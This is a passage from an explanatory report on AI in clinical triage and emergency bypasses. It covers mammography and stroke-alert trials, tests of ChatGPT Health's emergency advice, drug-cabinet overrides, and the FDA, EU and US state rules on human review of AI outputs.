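Unflagged women did not wait significantly longer on the days when others went ahead of them. But the scheme was small. The hospital screens about 31 women a day, of whom about three took part in the study (100 in total), and fewer than one a day had same-day imaging. The clinic already fitted in up to two same-day examinations before the study. A programme that used up the clinic's spare capacity would be more likely to delay everybody else.

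The biopsy row shows that speeding up one step can move the delay to the next. Expedited women had further imaging within hours but typically waited until the third week for a biopsy, because the clinic scheduled most biopsies as usual. The median wait was 5.6 days for the six expedited women who had cancer, compared with 73.6 days for ten flagged women with cancer on control days.

Some of these differences may be inflated. The expedited days depended on when a research coordinator was available, so they were not random. The 13-minute figure covers only the 94 women who got an immediate reading, and excludes six who did not, eight who declined to take part and five whom the coordinator could not reach in time. But no plausible bias would explain a drop from 36 days to about an hour.

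Mirai flagged 17 of the 25 cancers that screening found during the study. The other eight women stayed in the ordinary queue, and their doctors had no reason to hurry because the women were marked as low priority. Stricter cut-offs leave more women with cancer in that queue. AuntMinnie's *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans* describes an American study of two commercial systems in which the top 2% of scores contained half of the cancers found at screening. Flagging only those scans would use a few same-day appointments efficiently, but half of the women with cancer would not benefit.

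Google's trial better shows the effect on a whole screening population because it assigned women at random. Friedewald and colleagues reported that the average time to further imaging fell by 25%, from 25.6 days to about 19, and the time to a biopsy diagnosis by 30%, from 55.9 days to about 39. These reductions are much smaller than those in San Francisco because they include women whom the AI did not flag. Of the 79 women in the experimental group who needed more imaging, the AI had flagged 33, and 24 had the imaging during the same visit. If those 24 waits fell to zero and nothing else changed, the average would drop by about 30%, so same-visit imaging could explain the entire reduction in time to imaging. The AI flagged every woman who turned out to have cancer, but each group had only three such women.

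### Accuracy under time pressure

Little of this research measured whether clinicians judge less well when they have to hurry. In the TREWS study, clinicians were more likely to dismiss a correct alert between 3 pm and 7 am, even after adjustment for the patient's symptoms. Henry and colleagues suggest that on busy shifts dismissing an alert may seem quicker than evaluating it and completing the paperwork. They also cite earlier research in which a heavier workload made people rely more on automated tools. Both could be true if people under pressure choose whichever answer takes less effort. In that case, clinicians on a busy night will dismiss too many alerts if they can do so with one click but must fill in a form to confirm one, and they will approve too many drafts if approval takes a click but rejection requires a written paragraph.

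The San Francisco radiologists delivered almost all the immediate results within 30 minutes. They recalled 31% of the expedited women for more imaging, compared with 21.5% of flagged women on control days. Haste is one possible reason, but the radiologists also knew that the expedited women were at high risk, and it is easier to ask for another image when the woman is still in the building. The share of recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis was, if anything, higher in the expedited group (19% against 11%), though this difference could be due to chance. The deadline was also lenient, because radiologists could put off an immediate reading when they were too busy.

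Randomised trials of alerts support the systems more than they support deadlines. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial of a warning system that analyses nurses' notes. The trial covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, and in-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in units without it. In a Thai trial included in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with an AI alert, compared with about 60% without one. By three hours, the gap had narrowed from 8.3 percentage points to 5.5.

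None of these trials compared one deadline with another. Google's came closest because only its experimental group had a 30-minute target, but that group also had AI flags and same-visit imaging. To isolate the effect of a deadline, a hospital could give every ward the same alerts and staffing, then randomly assign some wards a 30-minute limit and others an hour. It would need to count wrong answers as well as late ones, because a shorter limit could reduce delays but increase mistakes.

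## When emergencies bypass review

A stroke patient can lose brain tissue during even a 30-minute wait for a reviewer, so hospitals keep ways to bypass their usual checks. People use "emergency override" to mean at least three of these bypasses, which carry different risks.

| Route | What triggers it | Who may use it | What is checked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI output reaches the treating team or the patient before review | The software's own finding, such as a blocked artery | Nobody has to ask for it | In a hospital, a radiologist still reads the scan. With a consumer chatbot, usually nothing |
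| A clinician forces an order past a block | The prescriber's judgment that the patient needs the drug anyway | Prescribers, sometimes only with a password or a pharmacist's agreement | The stated reason, if anyone reads it |
| A user opens a restricted record or drug without approval | The user's judgment that the patient can't wait | Staff with the right kind of login | A log of what they opened or took |

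Software decides that the case is an exception in the first route, and a person decides in the other two. That person may be tired, rushed or annoyed by the block.

### Stroke alerts sent straight from the scan

In the most severe strokes, a clot blocks one of the large arteries that supply the brain. Doctors can often remove it with a catheter in a procedure called thrombectomy. The sooner they start, the better the patient's chances, but first someone has to spot the blockage on a scan and assemble several teams.

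*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested Viz.ai software that starts this process before a radiologist has read the scan. The software analyses the images within about five minutes and sends an alert to the phones of the whole stroke team, who can view the scan and message one another in the same app. Four Houston hospitals switched the alerts on one after another, in random order except that the academic hospital went last.

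| | Before alerts (140 patients) | With alerts (103 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to thrombectomy | 100 minutes | 88 minutes |
| Median time from scan to thrombectomy | 85 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Independent after 90 days | 32% | 42% |
| Died | 31% | 13% |

After adjustment, thrombectomy began 11 minutes sooner with the alerts (range of uncertainty 4 to 18 minutes). Treatment times had not been improving in the months before the alerts, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the gain. The difference in patients' independence could easily be due to chance.

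Deaths fell by more than half, a statistically significant drop, but saving 11 minutes seems unlikely to explain it when disability hardly changed. Fewer patients in the alert group had a blocked internal carotid artery (13% against 21%), and fewer had a serious brain bleed after treatment. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues suggest that these differences may have contributed, although chance could explain either one.

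The trial also can't separate the effect of the alert from the effects of the image viewer and group chat. In *Workflow Improvements From Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Algorithms*, Ebirim, Le and Samaha (2026) later found that hospitals saved more time where staff engaged more with the software, but the number of users per patient made no clear difference. Adding more people to the alert list may therefore save little time.

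Because the trial included only patients who had a thrombectomy, it provides no data on false alerts. *Automated detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions using Viz.ai software* (Karamchandani, Helms and colleagues, 2022) compared the same company's software with specialist radiologists on 3,851 patients in an American hospital network. The software sent 281 alerts in a year, of which 172 were correct and 109 false. It missed 48 of the 220 blockages, or more than one in five.

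Of the 109 false alerts, 45 were useful because they flagged real blockages in the next branch of the brain's main artery. But the software missed most blockages in that branch, so when Karamchandani and colleagues counted them too, total misses rose from 48 to 141.

A false alert does little harm because doctors look at the scan before they operate. If each one took five minutes from each of ten people, the year's 109 would use about 90 hours of staff time across the network. Missed cases are more worrying. The ordinary reading should still catch them, but a team that has come to rely on phone alerts may be reassured when none arrives.

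Most studies elsewhere also found faster treatment, though their designs were weaker. In Sweden, the median time from scan to thrombectomy fell from 47 minutes to 35 after a region introduced similar software, according to *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system*. *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* found that patients were more likely to have a thrombectomy if staff had used the software, but staff may have been more willing to use it on patients who already looked like candidates.

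A Spanish study shows that a faster alert may not speed up the decision. *CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) followed 265 patients at two local hospitals that had to transfer people elsewhere for thrombectomy. The software's result went to a remote neurologist, who still decided on the transfer. Neither the time from arrival to the transfer request nor disability after 90 days changed much.

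Even so, thrombectomy began about 31 minutes sooner, probably because the local hospitals did detailed artery scans on more patients (81%, up from 28%), so the specialist centre had to repeat fewer. The researchers had expected the software to make those scans less necessary. This was a before-and-after comparison, and patients in the later group had reached hospital sooner after their symptoms began, so the software may not account for all of the time saved.

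### ChatGPT Health and emergencies at home

When a chatbot advises someone at home, no radiologist is also reading the case. About seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), so the user may have nobody else to ask.

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which can draw on a user's medical records, in January 2026. Researchers at the Mount Sinai health system in New York tested it within weeks. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the 60 scenarios they wrote in 21 specialties. Three physicians agreed on how urgent each one was. The researchers then made 16 versions of each scenario by varying details such as the patient's race, whether a relative played down the symptoms, and whether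 the patient had insurance. This gave them 960 interactions.

ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. But it sent 52% of the cases that physicians considered emergencies to less urgent care, typically a doctor's appointment within 24 to 48 hours. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. It also recommended a doctor's visit in nearly 65% of cases that needed only home care.

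The product has its own emergency route, a notice that directs people at risk of suicide to the 988 crisis line. In the test, the notice appeared less reliably when a user described a specific plan for self-harm, which signals greater danger, than in some lower-risk conversations. The test included only three pairs of mental health scenarios, enough to show that the notice can fail but too few to estimate how often.

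OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect normal use, because ChatGPT Health is designed for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions. It added that only a limited number of users had access and that it was still improving the product. The point about access is now weaker, because OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a release to users across the United States in July.

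The objection about the test format has some support. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that the 52% is based on only four of the 60 scenarios, two about an asthma attack and two about diabetic ketoacidosis. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 33 of the 64 versions of these four scenarios. It was also told to choose one of four letters and to ask no questions.

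Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic version of those four scenarios to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they could not retest it.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies sent to less urgent care |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

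Every answer behind the seemingly alarming free-text result told the patient to get care the same day. The scale had no same-day option, so the graders counted these answers as care within 24 to 48 hours. Many answers also told the patient to go to an emergency department if a certain symptom or reading was present, which a single-message test can't follow up.

The format doesn't seem to explain everything. With the original wording, the models made eight errors, all in 12 attempts at one asthma scenario. Someone with that kind of asthma attack could deteriorate while waiting for a same-day appointment.

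Conversation may not make the advice reliable either, because the advice depends on what people report. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a randomised study by Bean and colleagues in which language models gave accurate advice on written cases, but accuracy dropped sharply when members of the public supplied the information. Some users left out important details, and others misread the answer.

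Chatbots did better on psychiatric emergencies in a larger test. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that they underestimated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), though the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 16%. In all 23, the chatbots recommended care within 24 to 48 hours, often because the person had no active suicidal intent or was not currently violent. Each test message contained every relevant fact, but a frightened or psychotic person is unlikely to write such a complete message.

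The chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 of those cases, so a confidence cut-off would have caught none of them.

Newer models may do better. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model behind free ChatGPT, had roughly matched the company's most advanced models on its own health tests (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). Those tests can't show whether the crisis notice now appears when it should, because that also depends on the product's triggers.

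### Forcing an order past a block

Prescribers can click past most drug warnings, but not past a hard stop. Some hospitals use a restriction between the two. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, for example, physicians need a password to override certain interaction alerts (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015, *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*).

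A randomised trial published in 2010 tested a nearly hard stop that blocked orders combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The combination can cause dangerous bleeding because the antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect. Prescribers dropped the order after 57% of alerts, compared with about 14% in the control group.

But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had caused clinically important delays for four patients who needed treatment immediately, according to *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies. Some patients need both drugs despite the risk, and their doctors can manage that risk by testing their blood more often and adjusting the dose.

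The block may have prevented bleeds, which are harder to count than delays, so the four delays don't prove that it did more harm than good. Nearly all the studies in the review found that alerts improved prescribing. The trial does show that a rule that is right for most patients can still need a quick way to bypass it for the rest. A hospital could, for instance, release the first dose at once and require a pharmacist's agreement before the second.

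The same problem would arise if an AI system could block orders. Penda's red alerts avoid it because a clinician only has to acknowledge them before continuing.

### Drugs and records opened without approval

Many wards keep medicines in computer-controlled cabinets. Normally a nurse can take out only what a pharmacist has approved for that patient. An override gives access to a longer list of drugs, so a nurse can get one for a cardiac arrest without waiting for approval.

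*Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on cabinets, includes a Finnish study in which they saved nurses 32 minutes per eight-hour shift on preparing and dispensing medicines. The nurses thought that barcode scanning and lights pointing to the right drawer made the work safer. These features confirm that a nurse has taken the drug selected on the screen, but they can't detect that the nurse selected the wrong drug unless the system also compares it with the patient's prescription.

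An error of that kind killed a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville in December 2017. A doctor had prescribed a sedative, midazolam, for a 75-year-old woman who was anxious about a scan. The nurse typed the first letters of the brand name, Versed, into the drug cabinet's search and found nothing, because the cabinet listed the drug as midazolam. The nurse then used the override, typed the letters again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing.

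The nurse had several chances to notice the mistake. Vecuronium is a powder that has to be mixed with liquid, whereas midazolam comes ready to inject, and the vial carried a warning that it contained a paralysing agent. The nurse gave the injection and left, and nobody was monitoring the woman's breathing. In 2022 a jury convicted the nurse of criminally negligent homicide.

The case did not involve AI, and the woman was not an emergency patient. The nurse used an override meant for emergencies because a search had failed over a brand name. The nurse later told the state nursing board that staff used overrides every day. If so, seeing the override screen would not have alerted the nurse that this withdrawal was unusual.

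Emergency access to records, often called "breaking the glass", works in a similar way. If an unconscious patient arrives and the doctor doesn't have permission to open the record, the doctor states a reason and gets access at once, and the system logs the access for privacy staff to check. Easy access makes more sense for records than for drugs. An unjustified look at a record is a serious breach of privacy but causes no direct physical harm, while a doctor who can't see an allergy may give the wrong drug.

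### Why bypasses are risky

A bypass can be reasonable even when errors are common, provided that someone can undo them in time. With p and H again standing for the probability and harm of an error, and D for the harm of waiting, let k be the share of the harm that has already become permanent when a reviewer catches the error. If reversing an error costs little, the bypass is better when

p × k × H < D

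Suppose H is 100 for both an unnecessary thrombectomy and a wrong injection, and D is 0.5. A stroke alert is wrong 39% of the time, but a doctor checks the scan before operating, so k might be 1%. The expected harm is then 0.39, which is below D, so the alert should go out. If an injection is wrong only 1% of the time but nobody can reverse its effects in time, the expected harm is 1, which is above D, so the injection should wait for a check.

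Emergencies tend to raise both p and k. Early on, staff and software have little information. With the original asthma wording, the six models made errors only in the version that described symptoms without measurements. Ranji notes that ChatGPT Health was also more accurate when a scenario included vital signs or laboratory results. Emergency treatments are often powerful and fast, which leaves little time to correct a mistake.

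Routine use also makes overrides harder to review. Suppose a hospital has 20 real emergencies a month that need a cabinet override. If staff use the override only in those emergencies, a pharmacist who spends ten minutes on each case can review them all in a little over three hours. If staff use it 2,000 times a month, the same review would take 333 hours, and only one override in 100 would be for a real emergency. The hospital would probably check only a small sample, and a nurse who had already overridden the cabinet ten times that day would have no particular reason to pause before doing it again.

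Those 1,980 unnecessary overrides usually have a cause, such as slow pharmacy approval or a search that doesn't recognise brand names. Removing the cause is likely to work better than adding another warning to the override screen.

### Safeguards

None of the trials compared the same bypass with and without a particular safeguard, so the evidence for each is indirect.

Narrow triggers keep exceptions rare. The stroke software looks for one kind of blockage in patients whom staff already suspect of having a stroke, and in the American network it alerted on only 7% of them. A narrow trigger still has to track the right danger, and the crisis notices did not. Hospitals can also shorten the override list for cabinets. One American hospital in the review of cabinets removed some rarely prescribed drugs so that they would not expire on the shelf. Removing paralysing drugs in the same way from wards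 where nobody uses them would protect patients.

Staff should be able to undo the first step after a bypass. They can undo a stroke alert because it only gathers a team. The sepsis protocol in Henderson began with a large dose of fluid, which a nurse can't undo. Staff there could have examined the patient and drawn blood while a physician decided on the fluid.

For a chatbot, the cautious first step is to send the user to an emergency department. One unnecessary visit does limited harm, but more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to Medical Economics. If one in 1,000 of them made an unnecessary emergency visit, hospitals would see 40,000 extra patients a day. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots missed few psychiatric emergencies, but that 97% of their errors overstated the urgency.

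The system should notify a human about the case the moment a bypass takes effect. The Houston trial is the best evidence for this, although it measured speed, not how many errors the team caught. The notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. In Spain, it reached a neurologist, who still did not request a transfer until about an hour after the patient arrived. The 988 notice reaches a human only if the user calls, which is a lot to ask of someone in a crisis.

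Review after a bypass can help the patient concerned only if it happens before the harm does. A pharmacist who reads the override list the next morning can't save someone who received vecuronium by mistake, but may notice that nurses on one ward use the override for ordinary sedatives. Review should also cover patients who were refused a bypass or never got one. The drug-block study found its four delayed patients because it looked for harm from the block itself. A hospital that installed the same block as a routine software update and counted only the dangerous orders it prevented could have considered it a success.

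## What regulators require of human review

American federal law can exempt software from regulation if a clinician is able to check it. The European Union requires human oversight of high-risk AI, and some American states require a clinician to make or approve particular decisions.

### The FDA's test for exempt software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. Since 2016, the law has exempted some software that advises clinicians. The agency explains how it applies the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January. It is not legally binding. To escape device regulation, software must meet four conditions:

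- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or continuous measurements such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It supports a health professional's judgment and does not replace or direct it.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

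Mammography and stroke software counts as a device under the rule on images, even if a radiologist could easily check the result. Software that advises patients directly also falls outside the exemption.

To allow independent review, the FDA recommends that developers name the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out missing or corrupted data. These recommendations also apply to proprietary software.

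The test concerns what a developer designs the software to allow, not what clinicians do with it. Software does not become a device because a physician who could check a recommendation signs it after a glance. Software that fails the test is still legal, but its developer must meet the requirements for devices. The FDA has authorised some devices that work without a human reader, such as the eye-screening system for people with diabetes. The exemption therefore does not create a general duty to review AI output.

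### Urgent decisions

The FDA does not exempt software meant for critical, time-sensitive decisions from its device rules, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check the basis for the software's output. The agency gives examples in pairs of similar products, and it does not intend to enforce the device rules for one product in each pair.

| No enforcement intended | Regulated as a device |
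|---|---|
| Risk of a future cardiovascular event | Risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Choice of care for chronic low back pain | Choice of care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Risk of death within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant | Risk of death in hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

By the same reasoning, a sepsis alert that calls for immediate treatment should count as a device. But the 24-hour figure is only an example, and the FDA sets no general limit in hours or minutes.

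The FDA counts errors of both commission and omission as automation bias, and says that urgency makes the bias worse. It cites a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. The claim about urgency is plausible, but few medical studies have tested it.

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated a single specific recommendation as directing the clinician, so software that gave one counted as a device. The FDA now intends to overlook this if only one option is clinically appropriate, such as a particular antibiotic. National Law Review points out that the agency does not explain how it will judge whether only one option was appropriate.

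The other main change matters less than the leniency towards single recommendations. The FDA used to consider urgency and the level of automation when deciding whether software merely supported a clinician's judgment. It has moved both factors to independent review. Software still has to meet all four conditions to be exempt, so urgent software gains little, although JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* describes the removal of the earlier discussion as widening the exemption. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift, which seems right for urgent software.

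### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that overseers should be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must also be able to interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output in any particular situation, and stop the system safely. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

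Awareness alone is a weak safeguard. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI and had more than 12 minutes per case, but planted errors still misled them.

The right to disregard an output is more useful, but its value depends on whom the hospital chooses as overseer. Melissa Beebe, the California nurse who doubted a sepsis flag, needed a physician's approval to override it. A European hospital could name the physician as overseer, and a bedside nurse there could then need the same approval.

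The Act is much more specific about identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. In most such cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the Act has no equivalent rule for a cancer diagnosis.

None of this applies to medical devices yet. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review. It postponed the date for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delays to unfinished technical standards, assessment systems and official guidelines. The standards and guidelines may eventually give more detail on what counts as adequate oversight.

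Stand-alone high-risk systems have an earlier compliance deadline, 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act lists systems for triaging emergency patients among these, so some hospital software may have to comply eight months before the rest.

### State rules on denials and messages

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision after considering the patient's history and the treating clinician's recommendation. Software may still approve a request without a clinician.

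California's other law, AB 3030, covers messages about a patient's health that a clinic or hospital writes with generative AI. The message must carry a notice that AI produced it and explain how to reach a person. The notice isn't required if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. This exemption gives clinics a reason to have a provider review each draft, but even a hurried review can remove the patient's only warning. In the simulation with AI-drafted replies, physicians missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts.

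Illinois has a stricter rule for psychotherapy. Since 2025, a licensed professional has had to review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates.

### Utah's staged pilot

Utah's agreement with Doctronic reduces physician review as the number of cases grows. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived those requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

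Physicians approve prescription renewals in advance only for the first 250 patients. For the next 1,000 patients, they check renewals after the prescriptions have reached the pharmacy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the company to measure how often physicians agree with the AI, but the agreement sets no minimum rate for moving to lighter review. Even if physicians found no serious errors among the first 250 patients, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 1.2%, which would mean about 12 among the next 1,000 patients.

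Fierce Healthcare instead describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases. A sample of that size would include, on average, only about one of the 12 errors.

The system must escalate a case if the case's complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", which the agreement does not state. It must also escalate a case if pharmacy records show a more recent prescription with a different dose.

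In Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), published in May, the office proposed stricter rules for riskier drugs. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots but can cause bleeding, the system would ask about:

- unusual bleeding or bruising
- symptoms of bleeding in the brain
- new medicines that interact with the drug
- recent or planned procedures

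A single "yes" answer would send the case to a physician. Patients on these drugs would also need a physician visit at about 90 days and a review twice a year, with current laboratory results on file. The office wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. These proposals apply the principle behind Chow's rule by requiring more review where an error would do more harm.

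Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that Doctronic's pre-launch data showed agreement with human doctors in more than 99% of cases. That figure probably came from a study cited in the company's proposal, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care video or phone visits, not prescription renewals. In the pilot, the first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew.

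The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is encouraging if the reviewers are careful, but two physicians who skim their cases would also agree often. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in cases where its system and clinicians disagreed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, and an independent evaluation has since begun.

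After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase. Physicians approved every renewal in that phase, so these results can't show whether it is safe to review fewer. The state has since received about 40 new proposals, and its programme had grown to four companies by October 2026 (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

### Accountability and blame

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The board argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The American College of Physicians also objects to AI approving renewals unless a physician reviews them and is accountable at the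 time. On this view, a named physician matters because that person has a duty to the patient and can lose their licence.

In its memo, the state office questions whether ordinary renewals get such careful attention. It says covering clinicians often work through a queue of requests with little review of recent tests, though it admits that national data are limited. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval, either for 30 days or in the quantity last dispensed. But the office concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them in person, and that missing information matters most in the long-term illnesses Doctronic handles. The comparison weakens the claim that a physician's signature guarantees a proper reassessment, but it does not show that the AI's renewals are safe.

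Other critics doubt that human oversight works the way people imagine. One, quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says too many people see it as a panacea. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* argues that a more accurate AI can be harder to supervise, because people come to trust it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

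A rule that a physician must make the decision identifies who is responsible for denying an insurance claim, but it gives the patient little protection if the physician never opens the file. ProPublica reported an extreme case in 2023, in which doctors at the American insurer Cigna rejected claims in batches after a computer program picked them out, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process.

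Holding a clinician responsible can still help. Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse, refused to follow an alert to give fluids to a patient with failing kidneys, and someone with no duty to her might have complied. But the threat of blame can improve a decision only if the clinician has the time, information and authority to make a different one. A physician who has one minute per output can't make up for the lack of time by being more conscientious. It makes sense to hold the hospital or company that set the workload liable as well, because it can change the workload.

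Utah has moved partly in this direction. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for harm from renewals, and the state later listed clearer liability terms among its changes to the pilot. The original agreement had preserved patients' right to seek legal remedies from the company. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, still considered the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries.

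### Cut-offs, workloads and deadlines

The rules are more precise about who reviews than about the conditions in which they do it.

| Rule | Which outputs a person must review | Limit on cases per reviewer | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | None, but clinicians must be able to check the basis | None | None, though urgent software is not exempt |
| Article 14 | Not specified for medicine | None | None |
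| California, insurance | Every denial, delay or change based on medical necessity | None | Days for ordinary requests, hours for urgent ones |
| California, messages | None, if the message carries a notice | None | None |
| Utah agreement | All at first, then a sample and escalated cases | None | "Immediate" attention for urgent cases, with no number |

None of these rules requires a hospital to state its cut-off and how many errors it expects to miss. A regulator could require this without setting a single national cut-off, which would make little sense because the right value differs between hospitals and between uses.

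The lack of a workload limit is harder to defend. In the earlier example, a team with ten hours a day caught fewer errors when its reviews doubled from 300 to 600. Nothing in the table would stop a hospital from making that change, and the hospital could truthfully report that clinicians were reviewing twice as many outputs.

California's time limits protect patients from slow insurers, but an insurer can meet them with a decision that took 1.2 seconds. None of the rules sets a minimum review time or specifies what should happen to an AI output if nobody answers by the deadline.
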